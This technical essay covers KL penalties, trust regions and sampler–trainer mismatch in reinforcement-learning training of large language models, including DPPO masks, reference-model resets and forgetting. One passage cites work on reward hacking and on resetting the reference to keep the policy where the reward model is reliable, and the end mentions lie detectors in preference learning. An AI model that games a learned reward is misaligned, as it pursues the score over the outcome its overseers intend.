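Zhang gives two reasons why the model in training differs from the one that generated its samples. The samples may come from an old checkpoint, and the sampling software computes different probabilities from the training software even when the parameters are identical.

An agent may take dozens of turns and wait for a command to finish at each one. If training waited for the slowest agent, much of the hardware would sit idle, so some machines keep sampling from older checkpoints while others update the model. TMax lets the samplers run up to four steps behind. K2 pauses unfinished runs and resumes them in the next iteration, so a single response can come from more than one policy. In GLM-5's agent training, the software records which versions of the model generated each response and discards the response if the oldest version is too far out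 of date.

The probabilities differ because the two programs may add numbers in a different order or store them at a different precision. If their log-probabilities typically differ by 0.02 nats per token, the KL is about half the square of that, or 0.0002 nats per token. This adds up to 0.005 nats over one of Ziegler et al.'s 24-token continuations and 10 nats over 50,000 tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes agent training at a length of a million tokens.

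Small software choices can affect training. GLM-5 has a component that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. When the training software made this selection with an operator that could give different results on identical inputs, performance fell drastically after a few steps. A slightly slower, deterministic operator fixed the problem. In TMax, computing the model's final layer at 32-bit precision greatly reduced the largest mismatches for Qwen 3.5, while the older Qwen 3 showed no large mismatches even without this change.

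Lower precision does not always widen the gap. The company Applied Compute measured the KL between 16-bit training software and the inference software for Kimi K3, and found it about the same whether inference ran at 16 bits or with many weights stored in 4 bits. Its engineers suspect that the KL barely changes because only 47 per cent of the parameters K3 uses for each token are in low precision.

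Ivison and colleagues saw no instability in pilot experiments with fewer than 5 assistant turns, and increasing instability after 10. Their terminal tasks often need more than 20. Lambert concludes that training now fails because of drift from the sampler, not drift from the starting model. The turn counts fit this explanation but do not rule out others, because longer runs also spread one final reward over more decisions.

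### When the sampler and the anchor are different policies

In simple PPO, the previous policy both supplies the samples and anchors the update. In 2022, Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman separated these roles into a behaviour policy, which samples the data, and a proximal policy, which anchors the update. The proximal policy can then differ from the behaviour policy and be, for example, a moving average of recent policies.

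GLM-5's reasoning training separates the anchor from the sampler because the training and inference software can compute different probabilities for the same model. The anchor is the old model as the training software computes it, and the sampler is the same model as the inference software computes it. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.30, while the anchor gives it 0.24 and the current policy 0.26.

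| Comparison | Ratio | Use in GLM-5's reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor / sampler | 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 | weights the token, and drops it if the ratio is outside 0.5 to 2 |
| Current / anchor | 0.26 / 0.24 = 1.08 | PPO clipping, between 0.8 and 1.28 |
| Current / sampler | 0.26 / 0.30 = 0.87 | no separate limit |

The update has made the token 8 per cent more likely, but it is still 13 per cent less likely than when the agent generated it. Step KL measures only the change made by the update, so it leaves out the rest of this difference. The GLM-5 report calls this stage "entirely on-policy". If that means one gradient step per batch, clipping has no effect and only the limit on the first ratio is active.

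GLM-5's agent training again uses one limit for both jobs. The inference machines may receive new parameters several times while an agent is working, so recovering the exact old probabilities would require storing a long history of checkpoints. The software instead compares the current policy directly with the probabilities recorded during sampling, and ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval. The interval limits the combined difference caused by old checkpoints, software differences and the update itself. If the mismatch from the first two is large enough, a token can be excluded before the update has changed the policy at all.

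### DPPO's limit on probability shifts

A token's ratio is a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, replaces it with a direct measure of divergence. The training software maximises the average of

Σ M_t · r_t · Â_t,

where r_t is the current policy's probability for token t divided by the sampler's, Â_t is the advantage, and M_t is 0 or 1. M_t is 0 only if the divergence at that token exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the ratio further from 1. Replacing the divergence with |r_t − 1| gives back PPO's clipping.

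The divergence can be KL, with the sampler as the first argument, as in the PPO paper, or total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that |r_t − 1|/2 is a one-sample estimate of total variation. If there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, the total variation is 0.15, but the estimate is 0.083 when the common token is sampled and 0.75 when the rare one is.

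Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary for every token would take a lot of computation. One approximation uses only the most likely tokens. Another groups all tokens except the sampled one, which reduces total variation to the change in the sampled token's probability. The table compares this second approximation, at TMax's threshold of 0.1, with clipping the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It covers cases where the advantage pushes the token's probability further from the sampler's.

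| Sampled token's probability | Ratio | Clipping | Change in probability | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.003 | 3 | stops the update | 0.002 | lets it continue |
| 0.9 → 0.75 | 0.83 | lets it continue | 0.15 | stops the update |

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that ratio limits are too strict on rare tokens, which are often exploratory, and too loose on common ones.

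Ivison and colleagues found that DPPO limited the collapse in reward compared with GRPO when training on their terminal tasks. This supports the choice of DPPO, but DPPO was not enough by itself, since they also relied on the 32-bit final layer and on groups of 32 responses instead of 8.

DPPO stops an update from making a large shift worse but does not pull the policy back, so Hsu and colleagues' complaint about clipping applies here too. K2.5's mask is stricter because it removes the policy gradient outside its interval even when that gradient would bring the token back. K2.5 can do this because the mask does not apply to its squared penalty, which still pulls the token towards the previous policy.

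### Resetting the reference model

Another group of recipes keeps the penalty but moves the reference model. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it addresses a stall that sets in after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated reference KL dominates the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reinitialises the optimiser. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same problem and remedy. The penalty stays on throughout because it helps keep training stable and outputs varied.

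A fixed reference penalty should eventually cause this kind of stall as the policy nears its equilibrium, and the reset moves that equilibrium.

Suppose a reset happens every K updates, and number the policies from π_0, the starting model. During the update that begins from π_t, the reference is

π_s, with s = t − (t mod K).

If K is 500, the first 500 updates use π_0 as the reference, the next 500 use π_500, and so on, so the penalty measures the KL to a policy at most 499 updates old. If K is 1, then s = t at every update, the reference is the previous policy, and the term becomes β · KL(π‖π_t). This is step KL, with the arguments in the opposite order from the PPO paper. Like any step penalty, it has an effect only in the loss, and only starting with the second gradient step on each batch.

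A KL target then limits each stretch between resets, not the whole run. In the Gaussian example, distances add and KL grows with the square of the distance. If a run of 2,000 updates reaches a target of 8 nats in every stretch, its KL from the starting model at the end is:

| Reset every | Stretches | All in the same direction | Uncorrelated directions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 8 nats | 8 nats |
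| 500 updates | 4 | 128 nats | 32 nats |
| 100 updates | 20 | 3,200 nats | 160 nats |

To guarantee a total of 8 nats with four stretches, the target for each would have to be 0.5 nats.

Resets would also disturb the Ziegler controller. The measured KL drops to zero at every reset, so β would fall each time, as it does at the start of a run.

If training converges between resets, i stretches with penalty β lead to the same policy as a single, weaker penalty of β/i towards the original reference, as repeated step penalties did in the worked example. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference with weakening the penalty in practice. With the reference fixed, lowering the coefficient from β to β/i in the i-th stretch clearly improved on a constant β, but resets did better than both this schedule and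 a smaller β from the beginning.

That paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved reliable, while a smaller β lets it move anywhere within a larger distance. Training for longer between resets gave a better trade-off between KL and true reward. So, at least with a learned reward, true reward depends on the path the policy takes as well as how far it moves. The result is also evidence against resetting at every update, since the benefit depends on training for a while around each reference.

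### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Distance from the starting model still matters for skills that the new training does not exercise. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on a new task, by reinforcement learning or by supervised training on worked examples, and measured how much they forgot. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. The KL between the starting and fine-tuned models predicted how much a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96 as reported by Lambert.

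Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL on prompts for the new task, yet it predicted performance losses on old tasks. A team could therefore use it as a warning without keeping test data for every earlier skill. They also found the pattern in experiments with large language models and robotics models.

They argue that many policies can solve a new task, and that reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to the starting model because it learns from its own samples. Lambert adds that training on the model's own samples fully explained the advantage, while learning from failures as well as successes made no visible difference. This helps explain why models trained without a reference penalty don't simply drift away from where they started. Lambert plots a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for about a million episodes with β at zero. Its reference KL rose and then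 fluctuated, while the reward kept climbing.

The finding supports measuring reference KL more directly than penalising it. It is a correlation across training methods, so it doesn't show that holding KL at a target would prevent forgetting. A penalty might lower KL mainly by stopping the model from learning the new task.

The direction of the KL matters too. Lambert writes the predictor as KL(starting‖current), but the Ziegler controller measures KL(current‖starting). Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and training raises one of them first to 0.99 and then to 0.999.

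| Probability of the favoured answer | KL(current‖starting) | KL(starting‖current) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 0.999 | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |

The controller's measure has almost reached its maximum of log 2, while the other keeps growing as the model abandons an answer it used to give. Holding the first at a target would therefore not keep the second steady. But a team can monitor the second with little compute, because the starting model never changes. It can generate a set of responses once, and the software can rescore them under the current policy whenever the team needs a new measurement.

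Recipes without a reference penalty still guard against forgetting by other means. K2 adds a loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples during reinforcement learning. GLM-5 ends its training with a distillation stage, because one stage of training after another had eroded earlier skills. Checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers, and the advantage of each token is

log( π_teacher / π ).

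This is the negative of k1 with the teacher as the reference, so on fresh samples the update lowers KL(π‖teacher). The KL term was removed from GLM-5's reasoning stage to speed up learning, and a later stage with no task reward moved the policy back towards its earlier versions.

### Limits that adapt, and limits that don't

The limits in GLM-5, K2.5 and DPPO are constants set by the user. PPO's original penalty on step KL is also still used, with a fixed coefficient. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch, so it has no reference model worth staying near. Its GRPO baseline instead penalises KL to the policy that generated the samples, with β = 0.04. When rewards came only at the end of an episode, removing this penalty made the error rise during training instead of fall.

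Two recent methods vary the limit on distance from the sampler. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a DPPO-style mask and tightens it within a response as the policy drifts from the sampler on earlier tokens, because an early shift affects everything written after it. *Stale but Stable* (2026) adapts the limit to how outdated the samples are. Both adjust the limit to the condition of the data, whereas the PPO controller adjusts its KL coefficient to the size of the last update.

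Some more specialised work still adapts β to the reference KL, including the circuit-design system PowerGenie and the 2026 study of lie detectors in preference learning.
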